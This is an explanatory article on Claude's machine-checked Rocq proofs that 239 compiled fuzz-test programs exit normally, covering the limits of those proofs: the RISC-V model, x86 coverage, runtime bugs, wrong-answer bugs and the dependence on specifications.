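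EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property precisely. It concerns 239 test programs, each of which calls one of the libraries. Let $b$ be one of these programs after compilation, and $M$ a mathematical model of the computer that runs it. The theorem is

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, } b \text{ exits normally on } x \text{ in } M.$$

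A program exits normally if it finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The model $M$ has a RISC-V processor, the behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. It runs one single-threaded program that loads no external libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant whose core checked every step.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No person could review that much text, but a sound verifier makes that review unnecessary. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Where Claude patched a library first, the theorem applies to the patched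 version, so people who run the old one don't get the guarantee. Claude found no proof for some programs.

The guarantee holds only as far as the model of the computer matches the real one. Compiling a library for x86 processors, which most servers and many personal computers use, produces different machine code that these proofs don't cover. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof about the complete run of a Linux program on x86, which he believes is the first published proof of its kind. He notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. Both projects prove properties of the compiled program, so a faulty compiler can't undermine the result.

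A verified program can still fail because of bugs in software outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes fuzz tests on a verified Lean version of zlib, a compression library. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the proof had not covered.

The more basic limit is that a program can exit normally with the wrong answer. A library that read every 465 as 455 could still satisfy the theorem on every input. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults of this sort, which break unwritten rules for how software should behave but rarely cause the failures that automatic tools can detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

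A proof can rule out wrong answers only if the right ones have been specified. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic developer who had Claude translate part of the company's software into a formal language and reason about it in that form, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that a proof applies only to the formal description. If a model also writes that description and leaves out a requirement, the checker will accept a valid proof even if the software violates that requirement.

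Sometimes the specification needed for a proof already exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. The proof rules out many wrong outputs as well as crashes, and it was possible because the standard had defined the correct output decades earlier.
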